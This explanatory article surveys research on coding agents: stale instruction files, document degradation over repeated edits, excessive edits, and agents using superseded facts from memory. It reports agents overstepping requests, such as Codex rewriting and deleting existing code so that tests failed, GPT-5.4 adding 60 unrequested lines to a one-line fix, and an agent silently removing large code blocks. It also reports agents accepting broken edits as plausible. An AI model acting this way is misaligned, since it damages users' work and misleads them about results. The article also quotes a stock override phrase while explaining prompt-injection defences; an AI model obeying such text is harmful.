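The argument also depends on somebody knowing about both copies and choosing to keep them. A programmer who copies a function on purpose can leave a comment that names the original. When an agent writes a second version of a function without being asked, the other people on the project may not learn that there are two. Agents could in principle make duplicates easier to maintain, since an agent that has found all ten copies of a function can update them in a minute.

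### Instruction files as copies of the project

Duplication also affects configuration, especially the files that tell agents how to work on a project. Most agents look for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file. Some of the contents, such as a team's preference for one tool over another, exist nowhere else. Much of the rest repeats what the agent could learn from the project.

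dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. In 58 of them they confirmed style rules of the kind that programs called linters check automatically, such as the maximum length of a line. If the team changes the linter's settings, the instruction file is out of date. They also confirmed contradictions within 16 files. The file for a project called inkline told agents to put new components in the folder `packages/ui/components`, and further down it told them to create components in `packages/components`. An agent that follows this file can produce two parallel folder structures without making any mistake of its own.

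Different tools also look for different files. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor read AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. GitHub Copilot has its own instruction files but also recognises CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. A team whose members use three of these tools may therefore maintain three copies of the same instructions. The 356 projects in the paper's sample contained 612 instruction files. Teams also copy from one another. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of instruction files for Cursor, found that an average of 16.3% of a project's instruction lines also appeared elsewhere, and that some came from public collections of templates.

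Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Pages of Markdown* that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in their sample of company projects had not changed since they were first added. The figure was 24% among the popular open-source projects that dos Santos and colleagues examined, perhaps because more people work on those projects and notice errors. All 24 open-source projects with unchanged files had changed in other ways since the files were added, two of them more than 1,500 times.

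Treude and Baltes looked for stale instruction files with DOCER, an older program for checking documentation. DOCER collects the names of functions, files and other items in an instruction file, then looks for each name in the project's code as it was when the file first appeared and as it is now. It flags a name as a stale reference if it was in the code at first but has since disappeared. It flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of the 356 projects, but only 230 (1.3%) of the 18,048 references it could verify. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged 32 to be genuine. The rest were false alarms or unclear, so 23.0% may be too high. It may also be too low, because the method misses names added to the file later.

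Well-staffed projects have the same problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a file at the database company Supabase that still contained instructions to write for version 18 of React, a toolkit for web pages, 13 days after the team had moved to version 19. In the project for Codex itself, an instruction file contained directions to update a deleted document for 24 days after its deletion.

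### Agents follow the file even when they notice the conflict

When an instruction file and the code disagree, agents nearly always follow the file. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written coding standard and working code that did the opposite. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every point of conflict, even when the standard was worse. For example, it called for storing money as decimal fractions, which causes rounding errors, while the code stored whole cents.

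Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how a standard affects agents' decisions. With a correct standard, agents chose the better form in 100% of their decisions. With no standard, and only good code to learn from, they chose it in 33%. With a standard that required the worse form, they never chose the better one. An outdated standard is therefore worse than none, and the researchers advise deleting the file that contains it.

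Xu and Wu ran a larger test with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require progress to be reported with `print`, while every module used Python's logging system. They asked the agents to add a feature and didn't mention conventions in the request. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

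Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, but it still followed the file in 86% of those runs. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. In the other runs, it left the old code unchanged, so the outdated file left the project with two ways of doing the same thing.

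By contrast, the outdated file location in the test described earlier misled no agent, probably because an agent discovers that a location is wrong as soon as it looks there. Code that uses `print` runs without problems, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, and Claude Code adds that the model must follow them exactly, while the code arrives as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an outdated line in the file priority over the current code.

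If this explanation is right, another instruction should be able to reverse the ranking. The researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, all tests passed, and Codex stopped rewriting old code. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an explicit rule would probably help whatever the cause.

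Xu and Wu's sentence also makes the code the authoritative source on conventions, which it was in all 40 projects. But teams sometimes write down a new convention first and convert the code over the following months. An agent given the sentence would then keep writing in the old style. It would at least report the conflict, as both agents did in all 160 runs with the sentence, and a person could decide which style to use.

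### Whether instruction files are worth having

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents solve real problems. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. The study used models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Compared with having no file, developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average and model-written files lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

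The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests. But overviews of the project's layout didn't help them reach the files they needed in fewer steps, presumably because they could learn the layout by listing the folders. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent couldn't learn from the project, which would also leave fewer facts to go stale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this study and a second test, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), among the null or conflicting results on such files.

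Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer some evidence in favor of AI configuration files. Among open-source projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity after agents arrived rose by 27% in projects with such files and by 53% in those without. They caution that teams who write these files may be more careful in general. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since a file could improve the style of an agent's code without helping it solve more tasks.

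### Keeping one version

For teams that use several tools, the easiest remedy is to keep one instruction file and have the others point to it. dos Santos and colleagues suggest a CLAUDE.md with a single line telling the agent to read AGENTS.md. Similarly, instead of repeating the linter's rules, the instruction file can point to the linter's settings and explain when to read them. The explanation matters because, according to one of the guides they reviewed, Claude often ignores a bare path. Pointing to a file doesn't make that file any less likely to go out of date.

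Generating the file from the project can address that, provided the generation is repeated. Most coding agents have a command, often `/init`, that inspects a project and writes an instruction file, but the file reflects the project only at that moment. To keep it current, a program can store it with a hash of its source, a short code that changes whenever the source does. Before an agent uses the file, the program recomputes the hash and regenerates the file if the hash has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes using a hash of this kind for a map of project knowledge, and a similar check that stopped a catalogue of agent skills from drifting. It also describes a skill library whose introduction gave three inconsistent counts of its contents. These are one practitioner's experiences, without measurements.

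A generated list of functions might also reduce duplicated code. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, short descriptions of existing functions more than doubled reuse, and a program could extract much of that information from the code at the start of every session. The list would need to cover the whole project, because their agent explored less once it had a list of its own functions.

Automatic checks can find what these methods miss. Treude and Baltes point out that their two-moment comparison needs no new software and can run whenever somebody submits a change. Affected projects had a median of one flagged reference, so false alarms would take little time to review. But the check finds only names that have disappeared. It would not have caught the outdated rule in Xu and Wu's example, because `print` is still part of Python.

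Checks for duplicated code are similarly limited, because programs that look for repeated text find pasted code but miss rewritten logic. Comparing vectors, as Huang and colleagues did, could flag possible rewrites of existing functions in each pull request, although they studied only one project this way because of the computation required. A reviewer would still have to judge each match, since a high similarity score could mean either one shipping rule written twice or two unrelated limits that both happen to be 50.

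## What happens to a document that an agent keeps rewriting?

An agent can change a file by rewriting the whole file or by replacing one passage. Suppose the online shop's settings file has 300 lines, and the owner asks an agent to raise the price of the mug from $12 to $14. If the agent rewrites the file, the model generates all 300 lines again and the harness saves them over the old ones. If the model also changes the free-shipping threshold from 50 to 500 by mistake, the checkout and every later agent will use 500, and the old value survives only if somebody kept an earlier version. A stale copy can be corrected from its source, but here the faulty copy has replaced the source. Rewriting the whole file can also erase changes that a colleague has saved since the agent read it.

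With a targeted edit, the model doesn't have to reproduce the other 299 lines. In Claude Code, as finisky explains in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool finds the old text and replaces it. If a model instead rewrites the whole document, reproducing each line correctly with a probability of 99.99%, and errors are independent, it gets all 299 lines right about 97% of the time. After 20 rewrites, the chance that they are all still right is about 55%.

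### How DELEGATE-52 measures the damage

The 99.99% figure is invented. In April 2026, Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits by real models. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, Python code, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), usually five to ten editing tasks, and "distractor" files on a related topic that are irrelevant to the tasks.

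Grading such edits by hand would require experts in 52 fields, so the researchers made every task reversible. One of the documents is an accounting ledger from the nonprofit Hack Club, according to IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* The model first splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in a new session with no memory of the first. If it does both steps correctly, the rebuilt ledger matches the original. If it miscopies a $41 taxi fare as $14 while splitting the ledger, the rebuilt ledger will also contain $14, because the merge works only from the category files.

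If s is the original document, M the model, x₁ the instruction to split and x₂ the instruction to merge, the rebuilt document is

ŝ = M(M(s, x₁), x₂),

and its score is sim(s, ŝ), a similarity between 0 and 1, which is easier to read as a percentage. The next round trip starts from ŝ and uses a different task, but the comparison is always with s. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

Each field has its own program for calculating the similarity. The program splits the document into meaningful parts, such as ledger entries, and compares those, so changing an amount lowers the score but changing the spacing does not. The researchers tested each program by deleting parts of a document. With a quarter missing, for example, the score had to be 75% or lower.

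### Scores after 20 interactions

Every one of the 19 models damaged the documents, and the average score at the end was about 50%. The three strongest did considerably better:

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% |

A large loss here means a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

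Python was the only field in which most models scored 98% or more, the researchers' threshold for being ready for this kind of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the threshold in 11 of the 52 fields, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. AI companies can train models on code by running it and checking the result, which is harder to do with a recipe or a short story.

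Weaker models mostly damaged documents by leaving content out. Missing content accounted for 70% or more of the damage from GPT 4o, an older OpenAI model, and roughly a quarter of the damage from Claude 4.6 Opus. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. This makes a stronger model's errors harder to spot, since counting the entries in a 200-entry ledger won't reveal that one of the amounts has changed.

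Longer documents fared worse. The researchers cut one document from each of five fields to several lengths and gave all the versions to GPT 5.4. After two interactions, it scored 97.3% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of about 10,000. After 20, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. Distractor files also did more harm over time. Removing these irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20, so a short test would have understated their effect.

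### How small losses compound

If a document loses a fraction p of its remaining content at each interaction, the share left after n interactions is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The three strongest models averaged about 75% after 20 interactions. At a constant rate, that is a drop of about 1.4% per interaction (1 − 0.75^(1/20)), or about three entries in a ledger of 200.

The measured losses were not that steady. For GPT 5.4 alone, the constant rate that leads to 71.5% is about 1.7% per interaction. The table compares that rate with GPT 5.4's actual scores, the last of which comes from a separate, longer run:

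| Interactions | Score at a constant rate | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| 20 | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 18.7% | 58.7% |

The real curve falls faster at first and then flattens, though it was still falling after 100 interactions. It flattens partly because each environment has only a handful of tasks, which repeat once the model has worked through them. In a side experiment, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when it did and undid the same edit ten times, compared with 66.9% when it rotated through different edits. New kinds of edit seem to cause most of the damage, so an agent whose tasks keep changing might not benefit from the flattening, and the constant rate may be less pessimistic for ordinary work than the table suggests.

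Individual documents also degrade unevenly. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused more than 80% of the total loss, even for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs. A user who finds the first three edits perfect has therefore learned little about the fourth, and VentureBeat concludes that people need to review the work as it proceeds instead of once at the end.

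### How far the result applies

In the main experiment, the models had no tools. They received the files as text and wrote out the changed versions in full. When the researchers repeated the test with tools for four OpenAI models, scores fell by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's score dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

The harness was basic, so this result doesn't show that tools are useless. The model could read a file, write a whole file, delete a file, run Python code or declare the task finished. It had no tool for replacing a single passage, so it had to write a program to make a targeted edit. GPT 5.4 wrote out whole files about as often as it edited them with code. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that models cannot reliably write such programs for so many kinds of file, and that they "resort to reading and rewriting entire files" when they can't. The experiment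 doesn't show how well an agent with Claude Code's edit tool would have done.

Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and warns against treating the simple harness as representative of commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the notes contain no measurements of such a system.

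The round trips are a more serious limitation. Someone who wants a ledger split by category would normally keep the original and have no reason to rebuild it from the pieces. Half of the 20 interactions reconstruct something that already existed, and each reconstruction can introduce errors. The score can't separate those errors from the ones made in the original edit. Laban answers that the model can't distinguish doing an edit from undoing one, so merging category files is simply another task. This addresses the worry that models treat "undo" differently, but it doesn't show that ordinary work involves so much restructuring. Tasks that split and merge documents were among the harder ones in the benchmark, while small changes to the text were among the easier ones.

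Other features of the test make the models look better than they might in practice. Many working documents are longer than 5,000 tokens. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the requested edit, which left it with less to undo. The benchmark also measures only whether content survived, so a clumsy edit that is easy to reverse scores well.

Newer models have replaced all three leaders, and scores had already been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if this continues. Neither his comments to VentureBeat nor Microsoft's notes include a score for a later model, so the 25% loss is best read as a measurement of early 2026 models working without supervision or good editing tools.

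### Whether smaller edits prevent the damage

The obvious remedy is to have the agent change only what the task requires, but models sometimes change more, even when they are capable of a smaller edit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked models to repair 400 short Python functions. They had planted one or two small bugs in each, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In one case a single line needed changing, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other steps that nobody had requested. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

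They measured the excess as

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the function with the bug, G the smallest repair, M the model's repair, and d the proportion of the code that differs between two versions. The average excess was 0.195, so the models changed roughly a fifth more of each function than they had to. Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 made small repairs without the request, so it barely changed.

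This is good evidence for a one-sentence remedy, although two-thirds of the excess remained. However, the evidence concerns deliberate rewriting more than miscopying, and the functions averaged only about ten lines. Training can reduce the excess further. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to bring it down to 0.050 on kinds of bug that the model had not seen in training.

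Allowing only small edits limits the damage more strictly. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes an editor for AI-drafted scientific papers in which the model names a range of at most 40 lines and supplies the replacement. The program keeps the edit only if the paper still compiles and every citation and experimental number appears in an approved record. Yang asked Qwen3.7-plus to repair 192 damaged papers, each containing an unrelated sentence about a system with 12 layers. The program accepted 144 of the edits, and the unrelated sentence survived in 136 of them.

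The other eight edits had passed both checks. A targeted edit protects only the lines outside its range, and the checks on citations and numbers evidently did not cover everything inside it. Yang also reports that rewriting whole sections altered the sentence in all 192 cases, but a script made that change on purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how often a real model would alter it.

In all 48 refused edits, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. In normal use, Yang's program responds to a refused edit by rewriting the whole section, so a badly designed edit tool can bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Telling the model to turn the line into a comment instead raised the acceptance rate to 100%, but the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%.

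Laban recommends tools made for one kind of document, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger. The model would choose the entry and the category, and ordinary code would copy the amount. The taxi fare would stay at $41 even if the model put it in the wrong category. This follows from how the tool works, but VentureBeat's article reports no test of it.

### Comparing versions

A diff, which compares the old and new versions of a file, shows every change in the text if somebody kept the old version. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking an agent to add a few lines and finding in the diff that it had also removed large blocks of Python. Seeing the deletions there allowed the user to refuse the change.

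A diff is much easier to check when the edit is small. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, three experienced programmers compared pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. In nearly 95% of the cases where they reached a verdict, they found the repair that changed less beyond what the fix required easier to review. If an agent reorders a ledger or splits it into ten files, almost every line counts as changed, and one wrong amount is very hard to spot.

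Evidence from DELEGATE-52 suggests that another model may not be reliable for making the comparison. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well rebuilt documents matched their originals. When the two were of similar length, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the scores from the specialised programs. It tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

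Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advised IT Brew's readers to compare word counts for documents that shouldn't change, and to have agents save their output at every stage. Comparing word counts can catch missing paragraphs but not a change from $41 to $14, and most of the damage by the strongest models was of that second kind.

### Checking that the rest stayed identical

A program can check exactly whether an agent left the rest of a document unchanged, if it knows which parts the agent was allowed to change. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn each user's request into a set of limits before the editing begins. For a request to change a paper's title, suitable limits would allow two changed lines in one file and require the author's name and two section labels to stay exactly the same. An ordinary program then checks the edited version and refuses to save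 it if it breaks any limit.

To test this, the researchers planted damage between the agent's edit and the final save, for instance by removing a protected section. They used three small models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 30 tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Two kinds of targeted edit without limits | 46 and 57 of 180 | 132 and 120 |
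| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Limits written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Limits reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The limits stopped every planted fault while letting the agents finish most tasks. Targeted edits alone were not enough because they don't protect against damage that enters the file another way. In all 176 cases where the agent got as far as merging the edits, Git combined them without reporting a conflict, because it checks only whether two sets of changes overlap in the text and has no information about which changes the user asked for.

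The researchers chose which faults to test, and they tested them in short edits to LaTeX files, a plain-text format for scientific papers. The results show that the check works when damage occurs, but not how often models cause such damage. The check also can't verify that the edit itself is right. In a follow-up test, an agent asked to rename a section changed the same phrase in a nearby comment instead of the heading. The program accepted the edit because it stayed within the limits.

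Office documents are harder to check because much of their content is invisible in the text. A spreadsheet cell can display 340 whether it contains a formula or only the formula's last result, but only the formula will update when somebody corrects an entry it depends on. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document tasks, describes agents that completed a local edit but destroyed formulas, validation rules or heading levels, and accepted the result because it looked plausible. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word files, opens each document in Microsoft Word to inspect its lists, fields and layout, because the saved file alone doesn't reveal all of them.

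The ledger can be checked more strictly, because splitting it by category should move entries without altering any. A program can collect the entries from all the category files and confirm that they are exactly the ones in the original, each appearing once. This would catch a missing entry, a duplicate or a changed amount, but not a taxi fare filed under office supplies. If the original ledger remains authoritative and the category files are only copies, nobody has to merge them back, and a faulty split can be run again.

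## Why do agents use an old value when the new one is in view?

Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent in March that a mug costs $12, and in May that it now costs $14. In June a customer asks for the price. Both of the owner's messages are in the agent's context window, but the agent answers $12. Although the owner had reported the change, the agent used a superseded value, which is one that a later value has replaced.

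### Finding a fact and knowing that it is current

An agent with a long history usually passes only part of it to the model. A search program picks out the stored statements that look relevant, and the model answers from those. A wrong answer can mean that the search missed the new value or that the model received it and didn't use it, and better search helps only in the first case.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the second case in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the four were the current statement and three unrelated ones. After the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered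 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated value.

However, the outdated values were often true in the real world. In one pair, the first statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the later one named Thomas Kyd. A model may prefer Beaumarchais because of its training, not because his name came first. Training gives no such advantage to an invented mug price, so the effect might be smaller there.

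Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, found that the most capable models he tested answered every question correctly when they had the whole history and each change took the form "X is now Y". They would probably get the mug example right. Real conversations are harder because people mention changes in passing, or change one number and leave the model to work out what else depends on it.

It is unclear why outdated values influence agents at all. One possibility is that models tend to repeat text already in the context window. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. They reproduced the call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% beforehand, and most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text. Models might also repeat an old price that appears many times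 in a conversation, though the experiment didn't involve superseded facts.

### How often it happens when nothing is missing

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors in LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions. They used a version that supplies every session containing a needed fact, so failed searches could not explain wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong.

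They then classified the 36 failures by elimination. A model judge checked whether the answer was right but in the wrong form, whether the agent should have declined to answer, and whether it had reasoned badly from the current value. If none of these applied and the answer matched an outdated or incomplete version of the facts, the judge recorded a state-tracking error. (Fan and colleagues call this "state drift", but they don't mean drift between a copy and its source.) They counted a failure as a state-tracking error only if judges from two model families agreed, which left 16 of the 36, or 44%. Only one failure was an ordinary reasoning error.

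The 44% is best treated as an upper bound. Two people reviewed 12 cases from several benchmarks, chosen to include many that the judges had disputed. The model judge had put six of the 12 in this category, while one person put in one and the other put in three. The sample of 36 is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 60%. The 16 errors in this category are about 5% of all 306 questions.

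The category also includes errors where, unlike in the case of the mug, no value had been replaced. One user had a 5-gallon fish tank, a 20-gallon tank that came up in many messages, and a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child and mentioned once. When asked how many tanks the user had, including the child's, the agent answered two instead of three. Tracking errors made up 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combine several sessions, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about an updated fact. The model apparently had more trouble working out the current state from scattered remarks than choosing between an old value and a new one.

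Turning on the model's reasoning mode did not help. On 50 of the multi-session questions, accuracy was 84% with the mode off and 76% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How StateMemBench sets its traps

To study these errors under controlled conditions, Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 invented conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. A program first generates a list of events, such as setting a rule or changing a value, and computes the correct answer by replaying them in order. It also computes the answers of several "lazy readers". One takes the most recent mention, another takes the most frequent, and another repeats a stated total without recalculating it. Where a lazy reader gets a different answer from the full replay, the researchers have a trap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the events up as dialogue. The 322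 questions fall into five types:

| Type | The mistake it is designed to catch | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Keeping to an earlier decision after the facts behind it changed | 116 |
| Sequence | Repeating a calculated number after one of its inputs changed | 72 |
| Salience | Choosing the value people mention most over the valid one | 51 |
| Compound | Several of these together | 44 |
| Anti-trap | Dropping a value that is still valid | 39 |

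Sequence errors are the least obvious. In one of the paper's illustrations, a research team has 1,600 annotators and calculates from this that it needs five external ones. The 1,600 later changes to 1,200, but nobody mentions the five again, even though it depended on the old number. An agent can therefore record the 1,200 correctly and still answer "five". If the need is proportional, the team now needs only four (5 × 1,200 / 1,600 = 3.75, rounded up).

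The test includes anti-trap questions because, if every question involved a changed value, a system could score well by always using the latest value mentioned. In the shop, such a system might lower the mug's price to $11 because the owner said a competitor charges that much.

Scores on StateMemBench don't show how often agents make these mistakes in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only traps that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell into in at least three of five attempts when reading the whole conversation. The questions are answerable, since Sonnet 4.6 also had to get each one right at least two-thirds of the time when it saw only the relevant sessions. With the whole conversation in view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% correctly and GPT-5.4-Nano 27.7%. Length can't explain these low scores, since even the longest conversations had only about 15,000 tokens.

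### StateMem, step by step

Fan and colleagues' remedy, StateMem, replaces the transcript with a list of separate facts and records which facts depend on others. In one of their test conversations, a shopper orders 10 snack packs a week and remarks that two weeks will take 20. The shopper later cuts the weekly number to 7, then asks how many packs to order for a two-week trip.

1. After each message, a model extracts the new facts as separate entries, each with its source and links to any entries it was calculated from. "20 packs for two weeks" gets a link to "10 packs a week".
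2. In the same step, the model marks existing entries that the message replaces. When the shopper says 7, "10 packs a week" becomes superseded. The program keeps it as a record but no longer shows it to the model that answers questions.
3. An ordinary program follows the links and flags every entry that depends on a changed one. The 20 stays on the list, marked as possibly out of date.
4. When a question arrives, the answering model receives the active entries with their flags, and an instruction to recalculate flagged values from current ones. It should compute 7 × 2 = 14.

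With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative, a search for messages with similar meaning. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem answered 23.3% correctly and beat the best competing memory system, Mem0, at 14.9%. GraphRAG, which searches a network of linked facts, scored 22.4% with the smaller model, and its difference from StateMem was not statistically significant.

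These scores are low. Even StateMem, which did better, got 205 of 322 questions wrong and gave the trap answer on 158 of those. But the total understates its improvement on the traps. The similarity search got all 39 anti-trap questions right but only 27 of the other 283 (10%), whereas StateMem got 83 of those 283 right (29%).

Most of the gain came from step 2. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracting facts without marking any as superseded gave a score of 17.4%, and adding the marks raised it to 29.8%. The dependency flags in step 3 are harder to justify. Removing them from the full system raised the score slightly, to 37.3%, partly because the flags led the model to abandon still-valid values in longer conversations. On sequence questions, which the flags should help most, they raised Qwen's score from 13.9% to 20.8% but lowered DeepSeek's from 37.5% to 34.7%.

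Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed StateMem to counter the same lazy readings that generate the traps, so its lead is probably smaller elsewhere. On the full LongMemEval test, DeepSeek scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% when it read the whole history.

### A control for the extra context

A lighter version of the method works without a stored list. When a question arrives, the model rereads the conversation and writes out the history of each relevant value in order. It then applies fixed rules, for example that later values replace earlier ones and that totals must be recalculated. Adding this version to six existing memory and search systems raised their scores by 32 to 67 percentage points on a sample of 60 questions.

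Some of that gain could come from seeing the whole conversation and taking notes on it. The control therefore gave the model the same conversation, word limit and number of calls, but asked only for a summary of the relevant information. The version with value histories and rules still scored 15 to 32 points higher. With Mem0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score was 28.3% for Mem0 alone, 56.7% with the control and 71.7% with the histories and rules, so about two-thirds of the improvement in that case came from the extra context. On LongMemEval questions, the histories and rules added 12 to 25 points over the control with Qwen, but with DeepSeek the difference ranged from −5 to +5 points.

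The lighter version also beat StateMem, scoring at least 56.7% to StateMem's 28.3% on the same questions with Qwen. So if a conversation fits in the context window, tracing the values when the question is asked seems to work better than maintaining a list. A stored list is more useful for histories that are too long to reread.

### Changes that people only imply

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from early 2026, whereas Fan and colleagues didn't use frontier models to answer their questions. Its 400 scenarios are also harder in another way, because the later message never contradicts the earlier one. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. The agent has to infer that the cycling has stopped, at least for now.

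Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. Gemini's results depended heavily on the form of the question:

| Question | New message concerns the same fact | New message concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("does the user still cycle to work?") | 92% | 69% |
| Practical ("suggest a commute for this week") | 71% | 55% |
| With a false premise ("since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance") | 30% | 14% |

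Gemini could usually tell that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it usually went along with the old fact when a question assumed it was true, as people's requests often do.

Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so a system that treated all its memories as unreliable would do well on the direct questions and the questions with false premises. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the agent is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so some of the low scores may reflect reasonable caution.

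Chao and colleagues also examined errors in one memory system, LightMem. For direct questions, it retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases, but more than half of the answers in those cases were wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases the old entry was among the three closest matches, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of these old entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

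When the paper's prototype, CUPMEM, stores a new message, a model chooses whether to keep, retire or replace each older entry the message might affect, or mark the matter as unknown. This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were on direct questions and false premises. On practical questions, it scored 32% and 43% with CUPMEM, lower than Gemini without such a system.

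*MEME* (2026), another benchmark, has similar results for facts linked by a stated rule, such as "if my condition changes to high blood pressure, switch my medication". After the condition changed, six memory systems running on GPT-4.1-mini gave the new medication in 3% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the full transcript, did so in 5%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best when maintaining a single file of notes. It worked out the new medication when told of the change and wrote it down, which removed the need to infer it later. This closed only part of the gap and cost about 23 times as much as the same system with GPT-4.1-mini.

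Newer models have since replaced all of these. The results show that leading models had this weakness in the first half of 2026 and that it varied greatly between models.

### Details lost through repeated summarising

Many agents keep notes, which they rewrite as they go, instead of keeping old conversations in view. Patel tested the effect of this with 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it had the relevant sessions in full. When it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session without seeing earlier sessions again, it answered 77% correctly. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82% to 63%.

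Sometimes the agent had failed to overwrite an old value, but often the fact was no longer in the notes at all. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. In such cases, better judgement about old and new values could not have helped by the time the question was asked.

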